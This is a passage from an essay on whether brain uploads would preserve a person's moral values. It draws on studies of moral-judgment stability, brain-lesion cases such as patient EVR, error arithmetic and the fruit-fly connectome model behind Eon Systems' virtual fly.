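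Something like this happens with imitations built from language models. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model predict their survey answers. Given both an interview and other survey responses, the model got 72.8 percent right on a standard social survey. Two weeks later, the participants repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers. The simulations repeated theirs 95 to 96 percent of the time, so they captured much of what people usually say but little of how much their answers vary.

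### How often people disagree with themselves

To apply the standard, we need to know how much a person's moral answers vary. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five lives. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again six to eight days later.

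Forty-nine percent of the ratings changed. Many of these changes were small, but 14 percent of the ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. The share of ratings that switched sides ranged from 8 percent on the steadiest dilemma to 20 percent on the least steady. When people switched sides, they moved 3.6 points on average, about half the scale. Still, 46 percent of participants did not switch on any of the six dilemmas.

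Most of this instability seems to come from people who were nearly undecided and gave different answers in different sessions, not from considered changes of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited participants back for a third session. A considered change of mind should last, but those who had switched sides between the first two sessions had nearly five times the odds of switching again. Participants who reported changing their minds after reflection or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

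The survey may overstate how often people change their minds in real life. Participants were answering online for a dollar, not making real decisions about who dies, and some of the changed answers may be careless clicks. They were also mostly members of the public. A doctor with thirty years of practice might give more consistent answers, at least about medicine.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* when they asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, participants gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time when the choice was clear and 86 to 88 percent of the time on contested pairs. Two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same contested pair would disagree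 roughly 20 percent of the time, since either could be the unusual one. Only 5 of the 52 participants were consistent on every repeated pair. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because people took longer over their unusual answers.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, who departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They also estimated how much weight each person gave to factors such as years of life gained and number of children. Some people came to rely more on the factor they cared about most, possibly because they were tired or because they were working out what they thought. Others kept shifting their weights from session to session. Keswani and colleagues therefore ask whether an AI should match the earlier preference, the later one, some mixture, or none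 of these when a person's answers change.

This question is hard for someone training a model on a person's answers. An emulation partly avoids it, since a good copy of the brain would include whatever produces both the earlier and the later answers. But the builders still face it in choosing when to scan. The doctor's sleep, mood and health change from week to week, and a scan captures her in only one state. If the builders scan her at the end of a bad night shift and start every copy from that scan, all the copies begin with her judgment from that night. Each copy's answer could fall well within her normal range, yet a thousand copies would lean the same way, which her own answers over a thousand different days never do.

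### A comparison nobody can run

The kidney studies can compare a person with herself because she can face the same choice twice. The doctor can't face the upload's choice, because she has never been software and nobody has offered to edit copies of her. So p(s), her side of the comparison, is a fact about what she *would* do in a situation that will never arise.

We could describe the proposal to the doctor and ask what she thinks. Her answer would be useful evidence, but she would be imagining the situation from outside, with a body, a home and nothing at stake. She might also be forming a preference as she answers, rather than reporting one she already has. In the interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their view of whether a factor mattered while explaining their reasons, including two who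 did so about whether a patient's dependents should count. If the doctor has to work out what she thinks about edited copies, she might work it out differently when the copies are hers.

Asking her a hundred times wouldn't reveal her spread either, because she would remember her earlier answers. The order of questions can matter too. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) repeatedly gave 179 people a version of the footbridge dilemma, first raising and then lowering the number of lives at stake. Most were consistent, but about a quarter either switched at some threshold or gave answers that depended on the cases they had just seen. The upload's operators can avoid these problems by restoring a saved state before each question. They could measure q(s) as precisely as they liked, but they would have no equivalent measurement from her to compare it with.

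The comparison is still meaningful. In the roadmap's notation, it compares the upload with what the brain's own rule f would produce from the doctor's state, given the upload's inputs. But nobody can observe that result directly, so a claim that the upload matches her in this situation needs indirect evidence. One kind is how well they match in situations that both can face, which helps only if the match extends to the new one. Another is how well the upload's parts match hers, since researchers can test neurons and synapses without putting the doctor in a situation she can't face.

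### The faithful simulation problem

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, imagines telling a powerful AI to scan a person's brain and simulate it, and asks what standard to set for the simulated parts so that the result is not insane. Chaos rules out a perfect copy, so the instruction must specify which differences are acceptable.

We could define an *adequate* simulation as one that is nearly as valuable as the original for whatever purpose we had in mind. This is what we want, but to apply the definition the AI would have to understand human values, which copying a brain was meant to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky hopes for a simpler criterion, *faithful*, that would rule out harmful changes without the AI having to know which changes are harmful. It could also forbid many harmless changes, as long as it didn't require simulating the brain down to its quarks.

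In his example of a harmful change, the AI models serotonin with a tiny systematic skew, which turns the upload into a psychopath. This is a thought experiment, and he gives no evidence that so small a skew would do so much damage. Drug studies of serotonin are a better guide to that. The example matters to his argument because the fault is slight in each synapse but serious in the whole person.

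He would like to check faithfulness locally, by comparing simulated neurons and synapses with real ones in pieces no bigger than, say, two interacting columns of cortex. If all the pieces were right, the whole should be right too. He has a moral reason as well as a practical one. An AI that tested its method by running millions of whole simulated brains for ten seconds each might be creating and killing millions of people.

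But he also sees how a local check could fail. An error in one neuron might be as small as the effect of a single extra quantum of vibration, which is far below the brain's ordinary thermal noise and negligible by a local test. If every neuron has such an error in the same direction, though, the total may not be negligible. For example, random errors in how much serotonin each simulated synapse releases tend to cancel, but if every synapse releases slightly too much, the upload has a different brain chemistry.

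Yudkowsky argues that telling the AI to preserve only the brain's functions already assumes a judgment about what is valuable. A brain computes many things, including whether the total number of times its synapses have fired is odd or even. No upload will match the original on this for long, and nobody minds. We care about the doctor's decisions because we have judged them to be what her brain is for.

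Few people would argue over odd and even numbers, but other cases are less obvious. The doctor is short-tempered when tired, and she wavers over some decisions. Her employer might think an upload without those traits was the same doctor with some noise removed, but she might think her wavering is how she takes a hard case seriously. A builder who removes it makes a choice about her values, probably without noticing.

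Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a different standard in a comment on the essay. A model is adequate if an opponent as competent as the modeler can't tell it from the real system by its inputs and outputs. This standard allows for chaos, because a difference between two runs doesn't help the opponent if two runs of the real brain would differ too. It also rules out a copy that is too consistent. Christiano acknowledged that the standard works only if the opponent can learn to spot the differences that matter. He guessed that this is probably easy if the opponent is powerful and the difference is really important, but that Yudkowsky would think it far too hard to rely on. The test is also limited in the doctor's case, because the opponent can compare her with her upload only in situations that both of them can face.

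### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Some arithmetic shows how much the direction of errors matters. Suppose an emulation contains a million synapses that all contribute to some judgment, and the strength of each is wrong by about 1 percent. If the errors are independent, some synapses are too strong and others too weak, and the typical error in their average is

1% / √1,000,000 = 0.001%.

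If every synapse is 1 percent too strong, the average is also 1 percent too strong. That error is a thousand times larger, although the error at any single synapse is about the same size in both cases.

The errors don't have to be identical to cause trouble. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the average of N synapses is

1% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With a correlation of only 0.01, this comes to about 0.1 percent, a hundred times the figure for independent errors. Adding more synapses barely reduces it.

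Shared errors are easy to make because nobody can measure every property of every synapse, so modelers measure some cells and apply the results to the rest. Izhikevich and Edelman, for example, gave every area of their model cortex essentially the same local circuitry, taken from the visual cortex of cats, and matched the firing of their neurons to recordings from rats. That was reasonable for studying brain rhythms, but in an upload, any mistake in such a template would recur across the whole cortex.

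Suppose a brain makes a decision by adding up the considerations for an option and subtracting those against it. If the considerations in favour come to 20 units and those against to 17, the preference has a strength of 3. A shared error that makes every synapse on the favourable side 1 percent too strong would turn 20 into 20.2 and raise the preference to 3.2. If that side had a million synapses with independent errors of about 1 percent each, the preference would typically shift by only about 0.0002. A shared 1 percent error on both sides would also have little effect, raising the preference to just 3.03. Shared errors are therefore most dangerous when they affect some circuits more than others.

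### Why clear cases hide a bias

A common model of noisy choice is the logistic rule. If x is the strength of a person's preference for an option and b is a bias that the emulation adds, the probability of choosing the option is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + b)).

When x and b are both zero, the choice is a coin toss. As x grows, the option becomes nearly certain. A bias of 0.2 has these effects:

| Strength of the original's preference | Original chooses it | Upload chooses it | Difference in points |
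|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (evenly balanced) | 50.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 76.9% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 90.0% | 1.9 |
| 3 (clear) | 95.3% | 96.1% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.1 |

The bias is the same in every row. Its effect shows in the close cases, where a small bias can change the choice, and almost disappears in the clear ones, where the preference is strong enough to outweigh it.

The kidney studies give some support for using this rule. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a version of it to each participant's choices, and on contested pairs people were less consistent when the rule scored the two patients as nearly equal. This result is a little circular because they fitted the rule to all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones. Keswani and colleagues fitted it only to the unrepeated choices and found the same relationship.

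Suppose the hospital gives the doctor and her upload a hundred questions of strength 3. On average, she would give the favoured answer about 95 times and the upload about 96 times. The difference is less than one question, and it makes the upload look slightly more reliable than she is. To detect it with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, the hospital would need about 9,500 answers from each.

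Evenly balanced questions would reveal the bias with about 1,600 answers each, still far more than anyone could collect from the doctor. Ordinary tests also tend to leave such questions out. An ethics quiz needs questions with an accepted answer, and the designers of a personality test have reason to drop any question that people don't answer consistently. These practices make the tests better at measuring most things, but they remove the questions where a small bias would show.

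A shift from 50 to 55 percent probably doesn't matter for a single decision by a single upload, given how much people waver from one week to the next. But suppose a thousand copies vote on an evenly balanced question, with independent noise in each copy. If the copies are faithful, each side is equally likely to win. If each copy has a bias of 0.2, enough to produce that 55 percent, the favoured side wins about 99.9 percent of the time. Voting averages out the noise but not the bias, so the doctor's own inconsistency doesn't make a biased upload acceptable.

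The model leaves out a great deal. I chose 20, 17 and 1 percent to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody knows how an error in real synapses would translate into a bias in moral judgment.

 

Real brains also adjust their own excitability, which could shrink a shared error, and contain feedback, which could enlarge it. Independent errors don't always cancel either. If a judgment depends heavily on a few hundred cells, there are too few errors to average out. And if a cell's response curves upward, random errors raise its average output. For example, when the response grows with the square of the input, independent errors of 30 percent in the input raise the average output by 9 percent in every such cell.

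The least realistic assumption is probably that the bias is the same in every situation, since a missing mechanism might matter only in unfamiliar ones. If the bias were −4 in those situations, a preference of strength 3 would reverse, and an upload that had matched her on every familiar question would choose the option she likes less 73 percent of the time.

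## Can values change while ordinary test results stay the same?

Brain injury is the nearest human equivalent of an upload that passes its tests but decides differently from its original. A tumour or burst blood vessel sometimes destroys part of an adult's brain and spares the rest, and psychologists can compare the patient's test scores with their decisions. The most relevant patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. This area connects to regions that produce bodily responses to emotion, such as sweating.

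### Patient EVR

Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described the best-known modern case in 1985, a man they called EVR. Loring and Meador (2006) retell his story in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*. EVR was a successful accountant and comptroller. When he was 35 his personality began to change, and doctors found a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to the ventromedial cortex on both sides.

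He went back to work three months later. He soon quit to invest in a building partnership with a former coworker whom the firm had fired, and he lost all his savings. Several other employers hired him and then fired him for being late and disorganised. His wife of many years left him, he moved in with his parents, and a second marriage ended in divorce. He spent some whole days shaving and washing his hair. He compared brands and prices at length before buying even small items, and he refused to get rid of dead houseplants, five broken television sets and three bags of empty orange juice cans.

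None of this showed in his test results. Two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, on scales where 100 is average. A standard personality questionnaire put him in the normal range on every scale. He also did well on a card-sorting test that psychologists commonly use to assess the frontal lobes. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional, with no neurological cause, and that psychotherapy could help.

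Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR still knew how people ought to behave by giving him hypothetical social problems and moral dilemmas, and he performed normally. In one vignette, a psychiatrist refuses to treat a patient after learning that the patient once resorted to cannibalism to stay alive. EVR replied that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat any illness a patient has, not to judge what the patient did. This is a good answer, and the doctor with the upload might well have given it. *Somatic marker hypothesis* (Damasio, 1996) reports that such patients generally keep their social knowledge and can use it in the laboratory.

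EVR may have kept his old values but lost the ability to apply them to real choices. Damasio's explanation fits this reading. He proposed that when healthy people consider an option, they partly re-experience the emotions that followed similar choices in the past, and that these bodily signals steer them away from bad options. Patients like EVR can list the options and their consequences but don't get the signals.

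The main evidence comes from a card game with four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid the bad decks, and they begin to sweat slightly just before choosing from one. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't show this anticipatory sweating. But the review also reports that these patients are less consistent than other people even in simple preferences among foods, colours or famous people. Unusually often, they prefer X to Y and Y to Z but don't prefer X to Z. This makes it harder to say that their stored preferences survive.

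The worry for uploads is that their answers to questions may not predict their decisions. An upload with damage like EVR's might tell an ethics committee that nobody should edit a thousand copies of a person to make them work longer shifts, and then sign a contract that lets a company do it.

However, EVR would not have passed every ordinary test. His employers noticed that something was wrong, and presumably his wife did too. A hospital that watched such an upload work for a year would also notice. His case shows that questionnaires and puzzles can miss a serious change in how someone decides, but it doesn't show that such a change can go unnoticed in all familiar situations.

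Experts and employers also disagreed about Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848. The surgeon Henry Bigelow examined Gage and reported a full recovery of mind and body, and American medical journals mostly repeated this for almost twenty years. But Gage's old employers had thought him so changed that they wouldn't give him his job back.

### Fifty scenarios

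EVR's case doesn't show which moral judgments change and which stay the same. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They compared six patients who had ventromedial damage on both sides, all from injuries in adulthood, with twelve healthy people and twelve people who had brain damage outside the areas thought important for emotion. The six patients had broadly normal intellect, but all had weak skin responses to disturbing pictures. According to their families and clinical interviews, they also felt much less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than other people.

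Everyone read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to a question like "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Some scenarios had no moral content. The moral ones were either impersonal or personal. The personal ones involved an emotionally repugnant act, usually one that harmed someone directly. The researchers then divided the personal dilemmas by how much the comparison groups disagreed about them.

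| Kind of scenario | Number | Example | Patients' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | An everyday choice that harms nobody | No significant difference |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | Refused every time, like nearly everyone else |
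| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | More willing than either comparison group on all 13 |

On the high-conflict dilemmas, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the people with other brain damage. Koenigs and colleagues concluded that the patients had kept their explicit moral rules, including those against harming people and for saving more lives, but had lost the emotional reaction that normally helps people decide when those rules conflict.

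A bias in the logistic rule for noisy choices would produce much the same pattern. In that rule, multiplying the odds by 4.7 is the same as adding a bias of ln 4.7, or about 1.5. It turns an even chance of saying yes into a chance of 82 percent. But if a healthy person would say yes to a monstrous proposal only 0.7 percent of the time, the same bias raises this to only about 3 percent. Six patients answering eight such questions give 48 answers. We would expect one or two of these to be yes, and there is about a one in five chance that none would be. So the patients' perfect record on the clear cases is weak evidence that nothing had changed there. (This is a rough calculation, since it assumes that an average over people and dilemmas applies to each one.)

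The results on the impersonal dilemmas are harder to explain by a uniform bias, which should have shown up there too, at least where people disagreed. A study with six patients could easily miss a modest difference. But if the result is right, the injury changed judgments about smothering and pushing people, though not about flipping switches, and a tester who used only the impersonal cases would have missed the change.

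### Are the patients really utilitarian?

A utilitarian answer aims at the greatest total welfare, whatever the act itself is like. Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios don't test for this. They asked five moral philosophers to classify the scenarios. The philosophers judged that only 48 percent of the personal dilemmas set a utilitarian option against a non-utilitarian one, and counted just eight of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas as pure cases. Kahane and Shackel also doubted the emotional explanation, because healthy people had found the low-conflict and high-conflict acts equally upsetting to think about.

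Koenigs and colleagues replied by re-analysing their data with the philosophers' categories. The patients gave the utilitarian answer 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the healthy group and 49 percent for the other brain-damaged group. When the choice was between duty and self-interest, the groups did not really differ: the patients approved of the selfish act 6 percent of the time, and the two comparison groups 2 and 10 percent. Koenigs and colleagues defended the emotional explanation by arguing that the low-conflict acts are just as upsetting but also obviously wrong, so a learned rule is enough to reject them. The re-analysis is a good answer to the complaint about categories, but the role of emotion is less certain because the original study didn't measure anyone's reactions while they were judging the dilemmas.

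Later work partly filled that gap. Schneider and Koenigs cite two other studies that found the same willingness to cause harm for a greater good, and a third in which patients had unusually weak skin responses when endorsing such harms. Patients also judge failed attempts to hurt someone more leniently than other people do, because they weigh the outcome more heavily than the intention.

Even so, "utilitarian" describes these patients poorly. In experiments with money, they share less with strangers and are less likely to repay a stranger who trusted them. They are also more likely to reject an unfair offer, although accepting it would leave them better off. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the injury blunts patients' concern for others in most situations but also weakens their control of anger when someone provokes them directly. One injury can therefore make a person more willing to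 sacrifice a stranger for the greater good and also more easily offended by a bad deal, and the second change would have been hard to predict from the first.

Damage elsewhere can push judgments in the opposite direction. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to both hippocampi, which are best known for their role in memory. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others significantly less often than the comparison group, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* describes other researchers' findings of EVR-like personality changes after damage to the outer frontal lobes, the hypothalamus and the front of the temporal lobes. Because damage to any of these regions can alter moral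 judgment or personality, a builder can't protect an upload's values by copying one region especially well.

A person's answers can also stay the same while the reasons behind them get worse. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* reports that some studies of young people with head injuries found no shift towards utilitarian answers but less mature justifications. Two people who give the same answer to a familiar question for different reasons may well answer a new one differently.

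The age at injury also matters. Loring and Meador describe two people whose frontal damage occurred before they were 16 months old. Both grew up to steal, hurt or threaten others, and neglect their own children. Unlike EVR, they couldn't answer social questions correctly, presumably because they had never learned the answers. Schneider and Koenigs report a similar difference on the moral dilemmas, where people with early damage endorsed violent acts that served only themselves, while people injured as adults did not. The same region therefore seems to help people acquire moral values. An adult who loses it can still keep the rules they learned earlier, much as a frozen upload would keep the doctor's principles.

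Findings about these patients bear on the company's plan to edit distress out of the copies. Among Vietnam veterans with head wounds, those with ventromedial damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans. They reported normal amounts of fatigue and poor sleep but much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness. This is close to what the company wants, but patients with similar damage also make different judgments about when to harm someone. A precise edit might avoid this, since a lesion has many effects. But the company can't assume that removing distress would leave the rest of a doctor's conscience unchanged.

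### What relatives notice

Frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. Its behavioural variant often makes people dishonest, indifferent to social norms and less able to feel empathy. These patients also lean towards utilitarian answers, and a 2026 review, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, finds the effect especially pronounced in low-conflict dilemmas. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, patients' answers to these dilemmas were related to the amount of grey matter in ventromedial areas. Koenigs and colleagues' patients had answered low-conflict dilemmas normally. The difference may arise because the disease causes a larger bias, which shows even where healthy people all agree, or because it damages much more of the brain than a single lesion does.

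Strohminger and Nichols (2015) used this disease to study what makes someone seem like the same person. They surveyed 248 people who had a family member with one of three illnesses. Frontotemporal dementia represented moral change, and Alzheimer's disease represented memory loss. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis served as a control because it mainly attacks movement and has much milder psychological effects. The relatives reported how the patient had changed and how much the patient still seemed like the same person.

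Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia saw the greatest change in identity. Across the three diseases, the patient's moral traits mattered most to whether relatives still recognised the person, more than memory did. Strohminger said in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* that someone can change quite a bit and "still seem like basically the same person", but damage to moral faculties can make a person unrecognisable.

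In this study, the same relative judged both the moral change and the change in identity, so a relative who felt hurt or exhausted could have exaggerated both. Strohminger and Nichols found participants through online support networks, according to The New Republic's *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*, and people who seek support may be coping with unusually difficult patients. It is also hard to tell whether relatives mean that the patient is literally a different person or just very unlike their former self, a problem that *The moral self and moral duties* discusses for this kind of research.

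The result is still partly encouraging, because families seem to be sensitive to moral change. The doctor's husband or sister might notice a large shift in the upload's values before a psychologist did. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for an individual emulation requires most of the original's memories and skills, and relatives apparently care more about moral character, which it leaves out. But these families had lived with the patients, often through severe decline, so their reactions are poor evidence that anyone would notice a slight change, or one that appears only when somebody proposes editing copies.

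### From a lesion to an emulation

These cases show that a human brain can change in ways that alter moral decisions while intelligence, memory and knowledge of moral rules remain normal. They don't show that leaving out a level of detail would have the same effect, because a lesion destroys one region and leaves the cells elsewhere working as before, while a low-fidelity emulation would have every region working slightly wrongly.

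The two faults might look alike if the emulation's errors were uneven. If the builders of an upload used visual circuitry throughout the cortex, as Izhikevich and Edelman did in their model, the upload would be most accurate in the visual cortex and least accurate where the real circuitry differs most from visual circuitry. If that is the ventromedial cortex, the upload might read charts perfectly but make decisions like EVR. Nobody has tested this, and the circuitry may be similar enough across the cortex for the shortcut to work.

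People with a fault spread across the whole brain would be a better match. Head injuries often tear nerve fibres in many places at once, but they also destroy tissue locally, so it is hard to say which kind of damage changed the patient. Drugs that act on one chemical signal throughout the brain probably resemble a missing level of detail more closely than any lesion does.

Lesion studies also contain evidence that values are robust. In Koenigs and colleagues' study, the twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain answered the dilemmas much as healthy people did. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with severe frontal damage, remarkably like Gage's, who showed no change in personality, emotion or social behaviour when researchers tested him over eight years. Famous cases like EVR's make such changes seem more common than they are, because doctors rarely publish reports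 on patients who stayed the same. E.L. did have some trouble making decisions, though, which the standard tests didn't detect.

It isn't clear how much of this robustness an upload would inherit. E.L.'s injury was on one side, and his brain seems to have compensated for it. Slow-growing tumours also give the surrounding tissue time to adapt. An upload with faithful plasticity might similarly recover from its builders' mistakes, although it could also adapt into someone slightly different. A frozen upload couldn't compensate, but its errors might be so small that it wouldn't need to.

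One old case suggests that damaged brain tissue can do more harm than missing tissue. Loring and Meador describe K.M., who fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes. He developed severe epilepsy and became violent, stubborn and destructive. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of K.M.'s frontal lobes, operating on both sides. K.M.'s measured IQ rose from 83 to 94, though he took a different form of the test each time. He became pleasant and considerate, joined the army, and years later his relatives said he was his "old self". The scarred tissue had apparently been disrupting the healthy brain around it.

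K.M.'s case gives builders a reason not to assume that a roughly modelled part is always better than a missing one. But he is a single patient from the 1940s whose recovery nobody measured very carefully, and an epileptic scar is a much more severe fault than a 1 percent error in the strength of each synapse.

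## Are a wiring diagram and simple spiking neurons enough?

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has the largest completed whole-brain connectome, and researchers have used it to build models that include every neuron in simplified form. These models are at about level 4 of the roadmap's scheme, spiking neural networks.

Neuroscientists have long argued about how much a connectome reveals about what a brain does. They still disagree, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, although several new models suggest that a connectome reveals at least something.

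### The integrate-and-fire equation

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a voltage v, which changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

V_rest is the neuron's resting voltage, g is the input it is currently receiving from other neurons, and T is a time constant that sets how sluggishly it responds. Without input, the voltage leaks back towards rest, and at the threshold the neuron spikes and resets. Each spike that arrives from another neuron changes g by an amount w, which is positive for an excitatory connection and negative for an inhibitory one. The input then fades with its own time constant τ:

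dg/dt = −g / τ

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied these equations to all 127,400 neurons in a connectome of a female fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same properties, mostly taken from earlier fly experiments and models: a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45, a T of 20 milliseconds and a τ of 5. The only thing that distinguished one neuron from another was its connections. For each connection they set

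w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV.

With these numbers, a spike arriving through a single synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by about 0.04 millivolts at most. About 160 synapses would have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make the neuron fire.

The sign of w depends on which neurotransmitter the sending neuron releases. Software had predicted this from microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. About 7 percent of the neurons release dopamine, serotonin or a related chemical called octopamine. The model treats these neuromodulators as ordinary excitatory transmitters.

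The 0.275 millivolts is the only number in the model that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 reached about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's tubular mouthpart, when the fly is about to eat.

The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical links between some of them, and internal states such as hunger. Its synapses never change. Its neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron often has no activity to suppress.

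### What the fly model predicted

Shiu and colleagues first checked whether the wiring mattered. They randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones, and stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons again. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 out of 100 with shuffled wiring. The comparison slightly favored the real wiring because they had tuned their constant on it. But the real network still worked well when they changed the constant by 30 percent, so the tuning probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

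They then compared the model's predictions with the results of experiments on living flies. Many of these experiments used optogenetics, which means genetically altering chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off.

| Question | How well the model did |
|---|---|
| Which cell types respond to sugar? | It identified all ten that earlier experiments had found |
| Which of those ten can trigger feeding movements on their own? | All ten can, and it identified eight |
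| Which of those ten does a fly need for its normal response to sugar? | The fly needs five, and it identified three |
| Which of 106 cell types lift the proboscis when switched on? | It was right about 101 |
| Which neurons does a fly need for its response to water? | It was right about five of the six it marked as necessary, and four of the five it marked as unnecessary |
| Do two groups of touch neurons in the antenna both strongly excite a certain grooming neuron? | It correctly predicted that only one group does, although both connect to it directly |

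Overall, 91 percent of the model's 164 testable predictions agreed with experiment. This figure somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability, because 106 of the predictions were about whether a given cell type lifts the proboscis, and only 14 of those types did. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87 percent on these predictions. The model scored 95 percent and found 10 of the 14. On the remaining predictions, it scored 84 percent.

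The model's most impressive success was predicting that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. These neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it, so the prediction was unexpected. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in living flies and confirmed both parts of the prediction. Nobody had fitted the model to this result, so it is much better evidence for the model than another correct prediction about sugar would have been.

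They also tested how much their assumptions mattered. Making every synapse 30 percent weaker, and strengthening the sensory input to compensate, reduced the model's accuracy from 91 to 85 percent. Making every synapse 30 percent stronger reduced it to 88 percent. Treating glutamate as excitatory did more damage, because bitter tastes then no longer suppressed feeding. In real flies glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the brain.

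The uneven error did more harm than the uniform ones, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about shared errors. A model fly in which glutamate has the wrong effect might pass every test with sugar but still swallow something bitter.

Some of the model's mistakes had identifiable causes. It failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which has no effect in the model because that second neuron is already silent. The model also failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea is important for feeding. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, feeding fell as it had when they silenced Usnea. Usnea therefore seems to depend on these chemical signals, which the model leaves out.

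### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards some banana, stops to groom dust off itself, then walks on and eats. A cloud of dots beside the fly represents its brain activity. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

A few days later the company explained the system in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It runs in a loop:

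1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. When a leg touches sugar, for example, the sugar-sensing neurons fire, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's brain model calculates how the rest of the brain responds over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons that Eon selected. Two of them steer the fly and one sets its forward speed. Others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
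4. Controllers in a virtual body called NeuroMechFly convert these signals into joint movements for 15 milliseconds. The walking controllers had already learned to imitate real flies. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

Eon also connected a separate model of the fly's visual system, which had reproduced the results of more than two dozen experiments, according to Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome*. But Eon describes the visual activity in its demonstration as somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does.

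The company gives a long list of what is missing:

- the detailed shapes of neurons, their varied ion channels and realistic synapses
- hunger, arousal, hormones and other internal states, most of which the model lacks
- plasticity and learning
- most of the fly's senses and behaviours
- most of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body
- the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord
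- an accurate account of how the firing of an output neuron changes a movement, which Eon's team partly guessed.

It adds that a 15-millisecond step may be too long for some behaviours, and that the demonstration doesn't prove structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts that this explanation was candid but objects to the word "uploaded". In Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, he points out that the brain model only sends something like "go forward" or "turn left" to a body that can already walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control walking, and Eon simulated none of them. He argues that Eon could have replaced the connectome with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) and produced much the same video.

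Andregg replied to this kind of criticism by telling The Verge that he thinks there are different levels of uploading. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that if so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is any brain model that uses real wiring. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

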